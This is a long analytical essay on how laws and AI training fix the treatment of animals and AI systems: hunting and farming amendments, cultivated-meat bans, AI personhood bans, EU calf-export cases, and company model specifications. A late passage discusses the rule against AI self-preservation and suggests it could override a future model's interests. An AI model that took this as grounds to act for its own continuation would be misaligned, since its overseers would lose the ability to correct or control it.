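Missouri's result was close, and a recount confirmed it. Texas Legal Guide's *Article I, Section 36 of the Texas Constitution* lists the Texas exceptions, which allow regulation to protect the public from imminent danger, to prevent a danger to animal health or crops, and to conserve natural resources. None explicitly covers cruelty, but a lawyer might argue that a cruel practice endangers animals' health, or that a practice most farmers had given up was no longer generally accepted.

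Oklahoma's proposal was the most obvious attempt to freeze existing law. It exempted every statute and local ordinance from before December 2014, so the state could have kept all its older rules on animals, while a new ban on cages would have had to pass one of the hardest tests in American constitutional law.

North Dakota's Farm Bureau was openly worried about the animal welfare groups that had been campaigning in farm states. *ND voters add 'right to farm' to state constitution* (Nicholson, 2012) quotes the bureau's president, Doyle Johannes, as saying, "They're not going to stop." Supporters of the right-to-farm amendment said they had kept its wording broad to protect farmers far into the future. But the state's other main farm group, the Farmers Union, opposed the amendment because it might override local zoning and drainage rules. State officials were unsure what the new right meant.

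In Oklahoma, opponents of the amendment spent about $2.5 million against the supporters' $1.7 million, and support in one series of polls fell from about 49 to 37 per cent in the weeks before the vote. The Humane Society opposed the amendment, but so did the state's largest cities and several Native American nations, many of which were worried about water. Rausch and Rausch found that the No vote tended to be higher in counties with more surface water and more Native American residents. Fear of polluted rivers probably contributed at least as much to the amendment's defeat as concern for farm animals did.

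These amendments also protect more than the treatment of animals. North Dakota's covers genetically modified crops, and some of its supporters may have cared only about those. By the test of aim and object, the campaigns were deliberate attempts to make farming practices last, but only some of their supporters wanted to preserve the way hens and pigs were kept.

### Cultivated meat

Florida and Alabama passed the first bans on selling cultivated meat in 2024. Mississippi, Montana, Indiana, Nebraska and Texas had followed by 2025, according to Food Safety Magazine's *Texas Becomes Seventh State to Ban Cultivated Meat* (2025). South Dakota passed a ban in 2026. The bans in Florida, Alabama, Mississippi, Montana and Nebraska have no expiry date. Nebraska's law classifies cultivated meat as "adulterated food", according to CSG Midwest's *Cell-cultured meat remains focus of new laws and legislation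 across the Midwest* (2026).

The other three bans are temporary. Indiana's and Texas's last two years and expire in 2027, and South Dakota's runs from July 2026 to June 2031. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *S.D. Governor Signs Lab-Grown Meat Moratorium* reports that Governor Larry Rhoden vetoed the South Dakota legislature's first bill, objecting to "a permanent ban" on a lawful product, and then signed the five-year version. Rhoden does not want to eat cultivated meat, but he thought a permanent ban went against the state's values.

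Ranchers in these states pushed for the bans. When the first two governors signed bans, the leaders of their states' cattlemen's associations stood beside them, according to Fortune (2024). National meat groups disagreed. The National Cattlemen's Beef Association said it was not afraid to compete, and the Meat Institute, which represents the biggest meat companies, told Alabama's legislators that their ban was probably unconstitutional. One of the institute's members, JBS, was developing cultivated meat. *Meat Is Dead* (Mortazavi, 2026) attributes the bans largely to economic protectionism but also to deeper cultural anxieties, which would help explain why some states went further than the national industry wanted.

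Ranchers faced almost no competition from cultivated meat when these laws passed. The Texas Tribune (2025) found one restaurant in Texas that sold a cultivated product, salmon. Carl Ray Polk, Jr., president of the Texas and Southwestern Cattle Raisers Association, called the Texas ban "a preemptive position". Breaking it can mean a year in jail, a fine of up to $4,000, or both, according to The National Law Review.

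The bans matter for lock-in because they target the cheap substitutes that might end factory farming. A state can delay that end within its own borders, but it can't delay the work of laboratories elsewhere. When cultivated beef costs more than ordinary beef, shoppers lose little from a ban. If it sold for half the price across the state line, shoppers, restaurants and stores would lose a great deal, so the ban would become more expensive to keep when it mattered most. A right to hunt imposes no comparable cost on people who don't hunt, which is one reason to expect the hunting amendments to last longer. The temporary bans at least force legislators to consider the question again, although they could renew the bans each time with little debate.

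### Legal personhood for AI

A legal person is anyone or anything that can hold legal rights, such as the right to own property or to sue. Companies and cities are legal persons. In 2022 Idaho's legislators denied this status to "environmental elements", AI, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects in a single sentence, reproduced in *Idaho Legislation*. Environmental elements come first in the list, so the sponsors may have been thinking mainly of rivers and lakes, for which campaigners elsewhere have won legal personhood. North Dakota passed a similar law in 2023 and Utah in 2024, and both laws also exclude animals.

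Tennessee followed in 2026 with a law that excludes AI systems from the legal definitions of "human being", "life" and "natural person". Its Senate approved the bill by 26 votes to 6 and its House by 93 to 2, according to AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026), and the governor signed it. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, an EA Forum post, counts similar bills in twelve states since 2022. Oklahoma's House passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, and bills were also pending in Ohio, South Carolina, Washington and Missouri that June, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

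The sponsors' stated worry is cultural confusion about what AI is. Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* reports that Cody Maynard, who introduced the Oklahoma bill, said AI should have no more rights than "a hammer" and mentioned people who try to marry their AI companions. Pluribus News' *States want to clarify* reports that Thad Claggett, who chairs the House technology committee in Ohio, proposed declaring AI systems "nonsentient" and barring them from personhood. AI companies have a larger financial interest in the question than these legislators, but they are not leading the campaign publicly.

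The four states' laws on AI personhood are ordinary statutes, and a later legislature can repeal them as easily as they were passed. The Regulatory Review therefore goes too far in arguing that every such law closes the question permanently. Its objection is stronger if it means that nothing in the laws requires anyone to revisit the question. Texas gave its ban on cultivated meat an expiry date, but none of the four states did the same for its AI law, although the evidence on AI sentience is likely to change much faster than the evidence on the safety of cultivated meat.

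Denying personhood also leaves room for weaker protections. Hens are not legal persons anywhere in the United States, but cruelty laws protect some animals without giving them rights they could enforce. Legislators could in principle protect AI systems in the same way. Ohio's bill would make this harder, because a legislature that had declared all AI nonsentient would have to contradict itself to forbid cruelty to any AI system. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* calls personhood a hard question that legislators should avoid settling for the long term, and consciousness a scientific and philosophical question that they cannot settle at all.

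### Entrenchment in animals' favour

People have also used constitutions to protect animals. In 2002 about 55 per cent of Florida's voters approved a ban on keeping pregnant pigs in enclosures too small for them to turn around in. Only a handful of farms in the state used such enclosures, so the ban cost the industry little. Florida's citizens can use petitions to propose constitutional amendments but not ordinary statutes, so campaigners who wanted voters to pass the ban had to seek an amendment. The ban's place in the constitution is therefore weak evidence that they wanted it to be permanent.

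In 2006 Florida's voters made the pig clause harder to remove by raising the share of the vote that a constitutional amendment needs from a simple majority to 60 per cent. Supporters of the change had often cited the pig clause as an example of what did not belong in a constitution. The clause would have failed under the new rule, but repealing it now also takes 60 per cent. The same rule protects the hunting amendment, whose opponents won 33 per cent of the vote in 2024 and would need nearly double that share to remove it.

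Also in 2002, Germany's parliament added animals to Article 20a of the Basic Law, the national constitution, by the required two-thirds majority in both chambers. The article already obliged the state to protect the natural foundations of life. The new clause gives animals no rights that anyone could enforce for them, and German farmers kept sows in crates for years afterwards. It mainly lets courts weigh animal protection against constitutional freedoms, such as those of religion and scientific research.

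Florida's clause entrenches one detail of pig farming and would not help a chicken, a fish or an AI system, while Germany's entrenches a general aim and leaves each parliament to decide what that aim requires. If both lasted for centuries, the German clause would leave far more room for people to improve their views but do less to stop them from ignoring animals.

### How hard these laws would be to undo

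| Form of law | Examples | What it takes to undo |
|---|---|---|
| **Statute with an expiry date** | Cultivated-meat bans in Texas, Indiana and South Dakota | Nothing, unless legislators renew it |
| **Ordinary statute** | The other five cultivated-meat bans; the AI personhood laws | Usually a majority of each chamber and the governor's signature |
| **Clause in a state constitution** | Rights to hunt and to farm; Florida's pig clause | Another amendment, which voters have to approve, by 60 per cent in Florida |
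| **Clause in a national constitution** | Germany's animal protection clause | Two-thirds of both chambers of parliament |
| **Clause that no amendment may touch** | None of these laws | Replacing the constitution |

Germany's Basic Law forbids any amendment that would affect its principles of human dignity and democracy, but this protection does not cover Article 20a, which requires the state to protect animals. None of the campaigns described here tried to make a rule about animals or AI unamendable.

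Even constitutional clauses are not secure against later change. In *Constitutions Unentrenched*, Versteeg and Zackin (2016) used data on national and American state constitutions to show that most democratic constitutions are revised frequently and are therefore badly suited to entrenching anything. Their findings challenge the common belief that a central purpose of a constitution is to put broad principles beyond easy change. Germany's parliament, for instance, has amended the Basic Law more than sixty times since 1949.

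Versteeg and Zackin suggest that drafters also write detailed rules into a constitution to limit the discretion of the judges and officials who apply it, and that they expect to update the text as circumstances change. NRA-ILA's complaint about activist judges fits this explanation well. A hunting lobby that talks about "forever" may mainly want to control what a wildlife commission does over the next ten years.

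A constitution that changes often can still contain clauses that nobody removes. All 23 states that have adopted a right to hunt since 1996 still have it, for a combined total of about 378 years. If each clause had a one in 500 chance of repeal each year, there would be about an even chance of seeing no repeals over that period. At that rate, a clause has an 82 per cent chance of lasting a century but only a 14 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years. The calculation assumes that the risk is constant and independent between states, which it probably is not. If Americans turned against hunting, states might repeal many of these clauses within a generation.

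State constitutional amendments that protect hunting do not come close to locking in how animals are treated. Each applies only in its own state, and federal law can override it. Even where they apply, the amendments do not make kinder treatment unlikely in the long run, because voters who came to reject hunting could repeal the right.

### Who bothers, and how far they go

Nearly half the states have a constitutional right to hunt, so the claim that nobody will bother to entrench these questions is wrong about ordinary entrenchment. Many voters in those states were guarding against a threat that even the sponsors placed in the future. This fits the model of cost and threat if protection took very little effort or money. Legislators lost little by putting a popular measure on the ballot, and North Dakota's Farm Bureau won with an inexpensive campaign. However, the model assumes that those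 with the most to lose will try hardest, yet only three states have a constitutional right to farm. Hunting may matter more to people's identity, and hunters can see their numbers shrinking.

The claim is more plausible for lock-in itself, since campaigners who called their laws permanent used kinds of law that later voters could repeal. But they may have settled for what was available. Someone who writes "forever" into a state constitution might well choose a method that is harder to undo if it were as easy to get.

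The view that small interested groups exploit low public attention explains the organizers' behaviour better than the results. The NRA, the Farm Bureau and the cattlemen's associations acted much as Olson would predict. But quiet politics depends on the public not paying attention, and hunting amendments went to public votes, often winning 80 per cent. A lobby with that much support has little need to avoid attention. Low attention may still have spared these lobbies organized opposition. North Dakota's amendment drew little notice from outside the state and passed easily, while well-funded opponents defeated Oklahoma's. The two states also differ in their economies and politics, so these votes alone can't establish that attention made the difference.

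The prediction that laws entrench a practice once someone challenges it has a mixed record. It fits North Dakota's farming amendment and partly fits the hunting amendments, because the National Conference of State Legislatures lists well-organized animal rights groups among their causes, according to Gigafact's *Do about half the states, including Wisconsin, have a constitutional right* (2026). It fits the AI laws badly, because no strong movement for AI rights had appeared in Tennessee or Oklahoma when their lower houses voted 93 to 2 and 94 to 2. Legislators can settle a question in advance with little political risk when few voters care about it, even if no industry backs them.

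These laws were deliberate, so they can't show how common incidental lock-in is, but they do show that planned laws can have unplanned effects. A rule covering all amendments made Florida's pig clause harder to repeal, and Idaho's legislators dealt with AI and animals in a sentence that may have been mostly about rivers. If a state ever handed its constitution to AI judges who applied it as its authors understood it, a right that hunters won to guard against the next ballot campaign could last as long as those judges did.

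## Laws that fixed the treatment of animals without anyone aiming to

Some laws written for other purposes have shaped the treatment of animals for decades. The Treaty of Rome, which set up the European common market in 1957, is a clear example, because it helped to prevent Britain from banning the export of live calves while Britain was a member. Two American examples are less clear. Officials knowingly left laboratory rats and mice outside the Animal Welfare Act, so that effect was not incidental. A law from the 1930s still funds government purchases of surplus farm products, but these do less to sustain animal farming than some people fear.

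### Calves in the common market

The six countries that signed the Treaty of Rome wanted to remove barriers to trade. France in particular wanted buyers for its farm produce in return for opening its market to other countries' manufactured goods. The treaty's text (*Treaty establishing the European Economic Community*, WIPO Lex) lists five aims for a common agricultural policy, none of which is animal welfare: higher productivity, a fair living for farmers, stable markets, regular supplies and reasonable prices.

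An annex lists the products the policy covers. Invest NI's *Reproduction of Annex I to the Treaty of Rome* shows that the list follows the headings of a customs classification, beginning with "Live animals" and then meat. The drafters apparently adopted categories that customs officers already used, which gives some support to the guess that negotiators busy with other things will copy their definitions from existing law.

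Article 34 of the treaty banned limits on exports between member countries, but Article 36 allowed exceptions on several grounds, including public morality and the protection of "human or animal life or health". On paper, a country that was worried about its calves could therefore limit their export.

Campaigners tested this in the 1990s. Britain had banned veal crates from 1990, narrow boxes in which a single calf lives for about five months before slaughter. But exporters were still sending 500,000 to 600,000 British calves a year to other member countries, where farmers put many of them in crates. The RSPCA, Britain's largest animal charity, and the campaign group Compassion in World Farming asked the farm minister to stop this trade. He replied in May 1995 that he had no power to do so, and that he would not do so even if he had. The groups went to court, and the English judges referred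 the question to the European Court of Justice in Luxembourg.

In *Compassion in World Farming (Free movement of goods)* (1998), the European Court of Justice ruled against the campaigners. Everyone agreed that a ban would restrict exports. It would also disturb prices in the common market for beef and veal, which a 1968 regulation had extended to live cattle. Governments could no longer rely on the exception for animal health, because a 1991 directive had set minimum standards for calves in every member country, and they could set stricter standards only on their own territory. The judges treated the appeal to public morality as the animal health argument restated, and added that one section of a country's public opinion could not justify overriding a common rule.

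The list of products brought cattle into the common market, but it did not block the ban by itself. A later law, written partly to protect calves, removed the Article 36 exception that could have allowed the ban. A clause that protects animals by exempting laws about them from a permanent treaty could fail in the same way. Article 36 was roughly that kind of clause, and it stopped applying once the member countries had legislated together on the same subject. A better clause would have to say what happens when later common rules cover the same subject.

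In 1995 the treaty arguably made no difference, since the minister did not want to ban the exports anyway. By 1998 it did make a difference, because Elliot Morley, a junior farm minister in the new Labour government, had said he would ban them if the judges allowed it, according to Farmers Weekly's *Calf exports legal* (1998).

But common rules could also spread a reform. In January 1997 the member countries agreed that by the end of 2006 they would end individual crates for calves older than eight weeks on all but the smallest farms, whereas a British export ban would have protected only British calves.

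### Article 13

Compassion in World Farming had been trying to change the treaty since 1988. Its former chief executive recalls in D'Silva's *Winning campaign spotlight animal sentience* that its early lobbying of the British government "fell on deaf ears". By 1991 the group and its allies had collected a million signatures on a paper petition, which the European Parliament endorsed in 1994. Germany had also proposed a higher status for animal welfare in the treaty. When asked about Germany's proposal in Parliament, a British minister answered that the treaty already gave enough power to act where the government thought action appropriate (Hansard, *HC Deb 23 April 1991 vol 189 c430W*, 1991).

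The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 came with a declaration on animal welfare, and the Treaty of Amsterdam in 1997 with a binding protocol that called animals sentient beings. In *Our victory in enshrining animal sentience in EU law* (2020), D'Silva gives much of the credit for the protocol to Morley, who took office six weeks before the Amsterdam summit and won over the prime minister, Tony Blair. But Hansard's *HC Deb 18 July 1996 vol 281 c630W* (1996) shows that the previous British government was already proposing a protocol in July 1996, though it declined to press for an explicit reference to sentient beings in the body of the treaty.

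The protocol nearly remained an annex instead of becoming a treaty article. The convention that drafted a constitution for the European Union proposed no article on animals, but national governments added one in 2004, according to Grahnlaw's *EU TFEU animal welfare* (2008). French and Dutch voters rejected the constitution, but the article survived in the Lisbon Treaty and took effect in December 2009 as Article 13 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. That was 21 years after the campaign began and 52 years after the Treaty of Rome.

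Article 13 requires the EU and its members to "pay full regard to the welfare requirements of animals" when they make policy in certain areas, including farming, transport and research. They must also respect national laws and customs on religious rites, cultural traditions and regional heritage.

It left the trade rules unchanged. "Live animals" is still the first entry in the list of agricultural products, and Article 38, in the current treaty's *Part Three Union Policies and Internal Actions*, still applies internal market rules to them. The EU also gained no general power to legislate for animals. Vomáčka (2019), in *Animal welfare before the Court of Justice of the European Union*, explains that the EU has to pass such laws under its powers over farming, the internal market or the environment.

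The courts had already read the protocol narrowly. During the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic, a Dutch woman who kept a few farm animals argued that a ban on preventive vaccination broke a general principle of European law against needless animal suffering. In the *Jippes Case* (2001), the European Court of Justice found no such principle. Animal welfare was not one of the treaty's objectives, and the protocol covered only four policy areas. Officials had to take welfare into account, but judges would check this mainly by asking whether a measure was proportionate. Article 13 adds fisheries, technology and space to the list but otherwise keeps most of the protocol's wording, so Vomáčka is not surprised that judges still treat welfare as one legitimate public interest among several.

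Legally recognising animals as sentient can have little effect when a treaty sorts everything into two or three categories, as a 2025 case shows. A passenger claimed €5,000 from an airline after her dog escaped on the way to the plane in Buenos Aires and was lost. The Montreal Convention, which governs airlines' liability, covers passengers, baggage and cargo. The judges reasoned that a dog cannot be a passenger, so it is baggage, and the cap on compensation for baggage applies unless the owner has made a special declaration. The Court of Justice of the European Union said in *Air carrier liability* (2025) that the EU's commitment to animal welfare "does not prevent" this, provided that airlines meet welfare requirements during the journey. Verfassungsblog's *Sentient Companions Classified As Baggage* (2025) argues that the convention's text did not compel the result. Even so, the judges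 filled a gap much as the enforcers might in the invented treaty against coups, where a pig had to be either a person or property.

D'Silva says the recognition of sentience helped campaigners win EU bans on barren battery cages and on the near-permanent confinement of sows, and a partial ban on veal crates. This is plausible for battery cages, since the directive banning them dates from 1999, but governments agreed the limits on veal crates five months before the Amsterdam summit. The Lisbon Treaty also gave the European Parliament a share of the power to decide farm legislation, where before it had only given an opinion, and this may have mattered more than Article 13. Compassion in World Farming, which had long found the Parliament sympathetic, welcomed the change in its *Select Committee on European Union Written Evidence*.

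### The export ban that followed Brexit

Animal People's *How EU pays "full regard to the welfare requirements of animals"* (1998) quotes Compassion's political director, Peter Stevenson, predicting when the protocol was new that it could help end live exports. In Britain, leaving the EU helped end them instead. A law of May 2024 bans the export of cattle, sheep, goats, pigs and horses from Great Britain for slaughter or fattening. The UK government's *Export of live animals banned* (2024) describes the ban as "only possible now" that the country has left the EU. The RSPCA and Compassion each mention more than fifty years of campaigning in the same statement.

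The treaty explains most, but not all, of that delay. British governments could have acted from January 2021, when EU trade rules stopped applying. Ministers put a ban into a wider animal welfare bill that June, dropped the bill in 2023, and then brought back the ban on its own, according to Defra's *Animal Welfare (Livestock Exports) Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024). In a public consultation, 87 per cent of respondents had supported the ban, although people who answer consultations on animal transport are not typical voters.

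Trade policy may yet reopen the question. In November 2026 Britain and the EU published a draft agreement on food and farm standards that would commit Britain to follow EU rules as they change, as Fella (2026) explains in *UK–EU SPS and ETS agreements*. Under the European Commission's *Draft Agreement between the European Union and the United Kingdom*, EU rules would also govern animal welfare, apart from specific exceptions. The purpose is again to make trade easier, but this time campaigners and officials know what such an agreement can do to an export ban, and they can check the exceptions before anyone signs.

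### Rats and mice in American laboratories

Congress passed what became the Animal Welfare Act in 1966, after magazine stories about dealers who stole pet dogs and sold them to laboratories. One of the law's stated purposes was to protect the owners of dogs and cats from theft. It covered dogs, cats, monkeys, guinea pigs, hamsters and rabbits, but not rats and mice, the most common laboratory animals. In 1970 Congress extended it to any other warm-blooded animal that the Secretary of Agriculture determined was being used for research. The Department of Agriculture's regulations then excluded rats, mice and birds.

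This decision was deliberate and concerned the animals, like the invented ministry's provisional cage size for hens. The department had few inspectors and many laboratories to visit, and nothing suggests that it meant to settle the status of mice for good. The effect was still large, because rats and mice make up well over 90% of the mammals in American laboratories by most estimates. Laboratories that receive federal health funding have to follow a separate policy that covers all vertebrates, but a private company that funds its own mouse research does not.

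The exclusion stood for almost twenty years before anyone challenged it in court. In 1992 a federal judge ruled for the Animal Legal Defense Fund and the Humane Society, finding that the department had acted arbitrarily. Two years later an appeals court threw the case out because the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to sue that comes from being injured oneself. Standing is a general obstacle to lawsuits on behalf of animals, because animals cannot sue and the people who object for them can seldom show that they were harmed themselves.

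The Alternatives Research & Development Foundation, which promotes research without animals, then found a psychology student who said the treatment of rats in her college laboratory distressed her. In 2000 a judge ruled that she could sue. The department settled and promised to begin writing rules for rats, mice and birds.

Research organizations appealed to Congress, which within weeks barred the department from spending money on the new rules for a year. In February 2002 Senator Jesse Helms of North Carolina added an amendment to the farm bill, a law on crop subsidies and food aid, that excluded rats, mice and birds "bred for use in research" from the Act's definition of "animal". The amendment took effect that May, and the exclusion is still in the Act.

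The exclusion began as a convenience for regulators and became deliberate once someone challenged it. The third view, that low public attention helps small interested groups, predicts nearly every step. The challenge alarmed the laboratories but hardly reached the public, and the laboratories' allies put the exclusion into a long statute on other subjects, where few voters would look. The mice's daily lives did not change, but before 2002 a sympathetic Secretary of Agriculture could have protected them with a new regulation, and since then only Congress can. The lawsuit was not obviously a mistake, since the settlement might have held, but the campaigners ended up further from this goal than when they started.

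The amendment also extended the Act to other birds, such as parrots that dealers breed as pets, because it excluded only birds bred for research. Its supporters probably did not intend this. The department said in 2004 that it would write standards for these birds, but it had not done so when campaigners sued again. An appeals court let their complaint about the delay proceed in 2020. The department issued its rules in 2023, after its neglect had left the birds without standards for 21 years from the time Congress changed the law.

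### Surplus meat and milk

Vaintrob and West feared that the American government's surplus purchases could keep farms going without customers. The main authority for these purchases is Section 32 of an act of August 1935, which Congress passed after the Depression had ruined farm prices. Section 32 sets aside 30 per cent of the country's customs revenue for the Department of Agriculture every year, without a new vote. The department may use the money to encourage exports or consumption at home (for instance by giving food to people on low incomes), or to restore farmers' purchasing power through payments linked to production.

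Section 32 lets the Secretary of Agriculture choose which products to buy, how much and when, so the department does not have to buy meat or whatever farmers fail to sell. No more than a quarter of the funds may go to any one commodity, and most must go to perishable products without price supports of their own, which include fruit and vegetables. Congress also transfers most of the money to school meals and other child nutrition programmes. In recent years between one and two billion dollars has typically remained for purchases, while American farmers sell well over $200 billion worth of animals and animal products a year. Even if the department spent the whole remainder on these, it would buy only about 1 per cent of them. Vaintrob and West's reading therefore overstates this law's effect, because the purchases raise prices in a bad year but could not sustain an industry that had lost its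 customers.

Their fear applies much better to milk. The Agricultural Act of 1949 required the department to keep the price of milk between 75 and 90 per cent of "parity", a price meant to give farmers the purchasing power they had before the First World War. To do this, it had to buy the butter, cheese and milk powder that dairies offered at the support price. By the end of 1981 the government owned more than 500 million pounds of cheese, and two years later it was buying more than a tenth of the country's milk, so many cows were producing milk that went into storage.

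This did not last, because it cost too much. Congress reduced the support price, and in 1986 the department began paying farmers to send entire herds for slaughter or export. In 2014 Congress abolished the purchase programme that had succeeded the original one. But it has never repealed the 1949 rule, which each farm bill only suspends. If a suspension runs out, the duty to support the price of milk returns. This nearly happened at the end of 2012, before Congress passed an extension. Legislators keep the old rule partly because the prospect of its return forces them to agree on a new bill.

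Congress wrote the 1949 rule, a default rule about dairy farming, to help farmers, and later legislators have kept it for reasons unrelated to the treatment of cows. It is harmless as long as Congress renews its suspension every few years. If a future settlement made American law permanent, it would matter a great deal whether the drafters remembered to include the suspension, because the rule would otherwise take effect permanently.

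### Omissions that legislators repaired quickly

These three cases show that laws can fix the treatment of animals by accident, and that some of these effects last for decades after campaigners have pointed them out. They don't show how often this happens, because each case became known through people noticing a problem and fighting over it for years. An omission that nobody has noticed leaves no court records, and one that an official quickly corrected leaves few. All three cases also come from rich democracies with well-organized animal charities, so the delays might be longer elsewhere.

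Counterexamples are easy to find. When Hurricane Katrina hit New Orleans in August 2005, federal law did not require disaster plans to mention pets. Rescuers made people leave their animals behind, and some residents refused to go. Television showed pictures of this for weeks. The House of Representatives passed its version of a bill on the problem by 349 votes to 24, and in October 2006 a new law required state and local disaster plans to provide for people with household pets.

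When Britain prepared to leave the EU, its government did not carry Article 13 over into domestic law, and in November 2017 the House of Commons narrowly rejected an amendment that would have done so. After an outcry on social media, ministers published a draft sentience bill within a month. The version they introduced in May 2021 covered only vertebrates. That November, after a review of the scientific evidence, they added octopuses, crabs and their relatives. The bill became law in April 2022.

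| What the rules left out or blocked | When campaigners or the public objected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| **A British ban on live exports** | Early 1970s | A ban in 2024, after Britain had left the EU |
| **Protection for laboratory rats and mice** | About 1990 | Congress wrote the exclusion into statute in 2002 |
| **Pets in American disaster plans** | August 2005 | A new law in October 2006 |
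| **Octopuses and crabs in Britain's sentience bill** | 2021 | An amendment the same year |

Attention helped both quick repairs, but it also helped that nobody had much to lose. No industry profits from abandoned dogs, and the British sentience law sets up a committee to report on whether ministers have considered animal welfare, which does not by itself change how people boil lobsters. By contrast, protecting mice would have cost laboratories money, and ending live exports would have taken some trade away from farmers and hauliers. Both quick repairs also needed only ordinary legislation, whereas every member country had to ratify an amendment to the Treaty of Rome.

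These cases suggest that *e*, the earlier formula's term for the chance that raising a subject leads to a working remedy, is high when the remedy costs little and a single legislature can enact it, and low when an organized group would bear the cost. The formula also wrongly treats having no effect as the worst possible result of raising a subject. In the case of the mice, raising the subject led Congress to make their exclusion harder to remove.

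## How attitudes to non-humans enter the goals of AI systems

An AI system can have an attitude to animals that nobody chose. Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini answer questions about farming, pest control and meals, and their answers reflect how much weight, if any, they give to animals. That weight comes largely from the text the systems learn from, the ratings that shape their answers, and the gaps in their developers' instructions. If later systems inherited the same attitude and people let them make more decisions, the result could be an incidental lock-in.

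### From training text to a chicken shed

Suppose a farmer asks an AI system for the cheapest design for a shed that holds 20,000 laying hens.

The system's developer first trained a model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. The collection includes poultry manuals and equipment catalogues, most of which treat a hen's health as a factor in egg production. It also includes campaigners' reports on battery cages, but few of those contain building plans. A model that continues the farmer's question with typical text will therefore describe a densely stocked, well-ventilated shed. Faunalytics' *CompassionBench*, an article by the makers of a test of AI attitudes to animals, notes that models tend to reproduce familiar human attitudes, with empathy for dogs and dolphins and little concern for pigs and chickens.

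Next, people or other AI models compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model to give more answers like the ones they prefer. Suppose one answer describes the cheapest legal shed for the farmer, and another adds a paragraph on what the birds would go through. The raters' instructions mention accuracy and relevance but not animals. Sixty per cent of the raters choose the shorter answer because the farmer asked only about cost.

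Training can turn this mild preference into nearly uniform behaviour. One standard method pushes the odds between two answers towards their original odds multiplied by exp(Δr/β). Here Δr is the difference between the two answers' scores, as inferred from the ratings, and a smaller β lets the model move further from its earlier behaviour. A 60–40 split gives a Δr of ln 1.5, or about 0.41. If the model originally gave the two answers equally often and β is 0.1, the odds become 1.5 to the power of 10, or about 58 to 1. The model then leaves out the hens 98 per cent of the time, though it would have included the extra paragraph just as often if 60 per cent of the raters had liked it.

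AI raters may not correct the omission, since they learned from similar text. Anthropic has used a written "constitution" to guide such ratings. According to Hills's *Anthropic Revamps Claude's AI Constitution to Address Potential Consciousness*, the first version, from 2023, drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. The people who wrote those texts had no reason to consider animals such as hens.

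A model specification, the developer's written account of how its AI should behave, could fill the gap. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) tells the model to obey the law and to assume that users have goals like those of "an average, reasonable human being". Its closest example to the chicken shed case is a request for a tobacco company's business plan. The spec approves an answer that starts on the plan and rejects one that starts with ethical questions. A model that treated the farmer the same way would design the shed to whatever standard local law required. That would rule out barren battery cages in the European Union but allow them in much of the United States.

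The same model could probably make a good case against cages if the farmer asked for one. Models scored almost perfectly on CompassionBench when they were given the marking criteria in advance. So the main thing left unchosen in training is whether a model brings up animals when the user hasn't mentioned them. This matters a great deal for hens, because a farmer who wants a cheap shed is unlikely to mention them except to say how many there are.

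### What the three companies have written

Claude's current constitution, which Anthropic published in January 2026, goes furthest on animals. Participants in the EA Forum's debate week quoted the relevant line as "Welfare of animals and of all sentient beings". This is one of many values for Claude to weigh when a request might cause harm, and the constitution does not specify how much weight it should get. So Claude could tell a farmer that a slightly larger shed would spare the birds a good deal of suffering, or it could give more weight to the farmer's freedom to decide.

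The constitution is less definite about Claude itself. Fortune (2026) quotes Anthropic as wanting neither to overstate the chance that Claude matters morally "nor dismiss it out of hand". Anthropic writes that if Claude has something like satisfaction or discomfort, "these experiences matter to us". The company expects to revise the constitution as its thinking changes.

OpenAI's specification opens with the principle that "Human safety and human rights are paramount to OpenAI's mission". On moral questions, the model should normally explain the main views "without taking a stance", but it should clearly condemn fundamental violations of human rights, such as slavery. Because this exception covers only humans, a user who asks whether battery cages should be legal will probably get a summary of the main views.

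OpenAI says it wants this neutrality because an assistant should help humanity, not shape it. It acknowledges that the model may stay neutral on things some people consider wrong, so it foresaw this side effect. The specification also includes a question about whether to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder. OpenAI rejects an answer that favours adoption because an "overly moralistic tone might alienate those considering breeders for valid reasons". Although the example involves dogs, OpenAI's concern is how customers feel when an AI lectures them.

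Under OpenAI's specification, the model "should not make confident claims about its own subjective experience or consciousness". OpenAI presents this as a practical default that reflects the current state of the science. The model should also not raise the subject unprompted, so fewer users will think to ask. This is a mild form of the risk that a developer could train a digital mind never to argue for its own interests. The rule is also a guideline, the lowest level of authority in the specification, and companies that build products on OpenAI's models can override it. The invented company that had its AI deny having feelings to shorten customer calls could therefore probably do so within these rules.

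Another rule, which no customer can override, forbids the model to adopt goals of its own, including self-preservation. OpenAI wrote it to keep AI systems under control, not to settle what they are owed, and there are good safety reasons for it. But if a future model had an interest in continuing to exist, the rule would prevent it from acting on that interest.

Google does not seem to have published a comparable account of the values it wants Gemini to have. Google (2026) describes reviews before each launch and monitoring afterwards to "detect activity and behavior that suggests misuse of our consumer products". *Gemini* (2026), from the news site Electron Libre, contrasts this procedural approach with Anthropic's constitution. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* outline how Google designed and tested each model. Without a published position on animals, outsiders can learn Gemini's attitude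 to them only by testing the model.

A passage is labeled "deliberate" below if its writers addressed the question and answered it, "open" if they addressed it and left it undecided, and "incidental" if its effect follows from a rule or a silence about something else. None of these passages is an attempt at deliberate lock-in, since no company claims that its text is permanent.

| Passage | Effect on non-humans | Label |
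|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic on animals** | Their welfare counts, by an unstated amount | Deliberate |
| **Anthropic on Claude's status** | Uncertain, and possibly important | Open |
| **OpenAI on moral questions** | Neutral on cages, not on slavery | Incidental |
| **OpenAI on consciousness** | No confident answer, and the model does not raise the subject | Open |
| **OpenAI on self-preservation** | The model may not act for its own sake | Incidental |
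| **Google's silence** | Whatever training and testing happen to produce | Incidental |

A written rule does not guarantee the behaviour it describes. *SpecEval* (2025) tests how closely models follow such documents, and OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect the specification.

### Tests of what models do

AnimalHarmBench, from 2025, was the first large test of the harm that AI answers might do to animals. It put more than 3,000 questions to AI models and used other models to judge the answers. *Road to AnimalHarmBench* explains that European law influenced the design. The EU's AI Act does not mention animals, but the EU treaty's clause on animal welfare, Article 13, covers technology policy.

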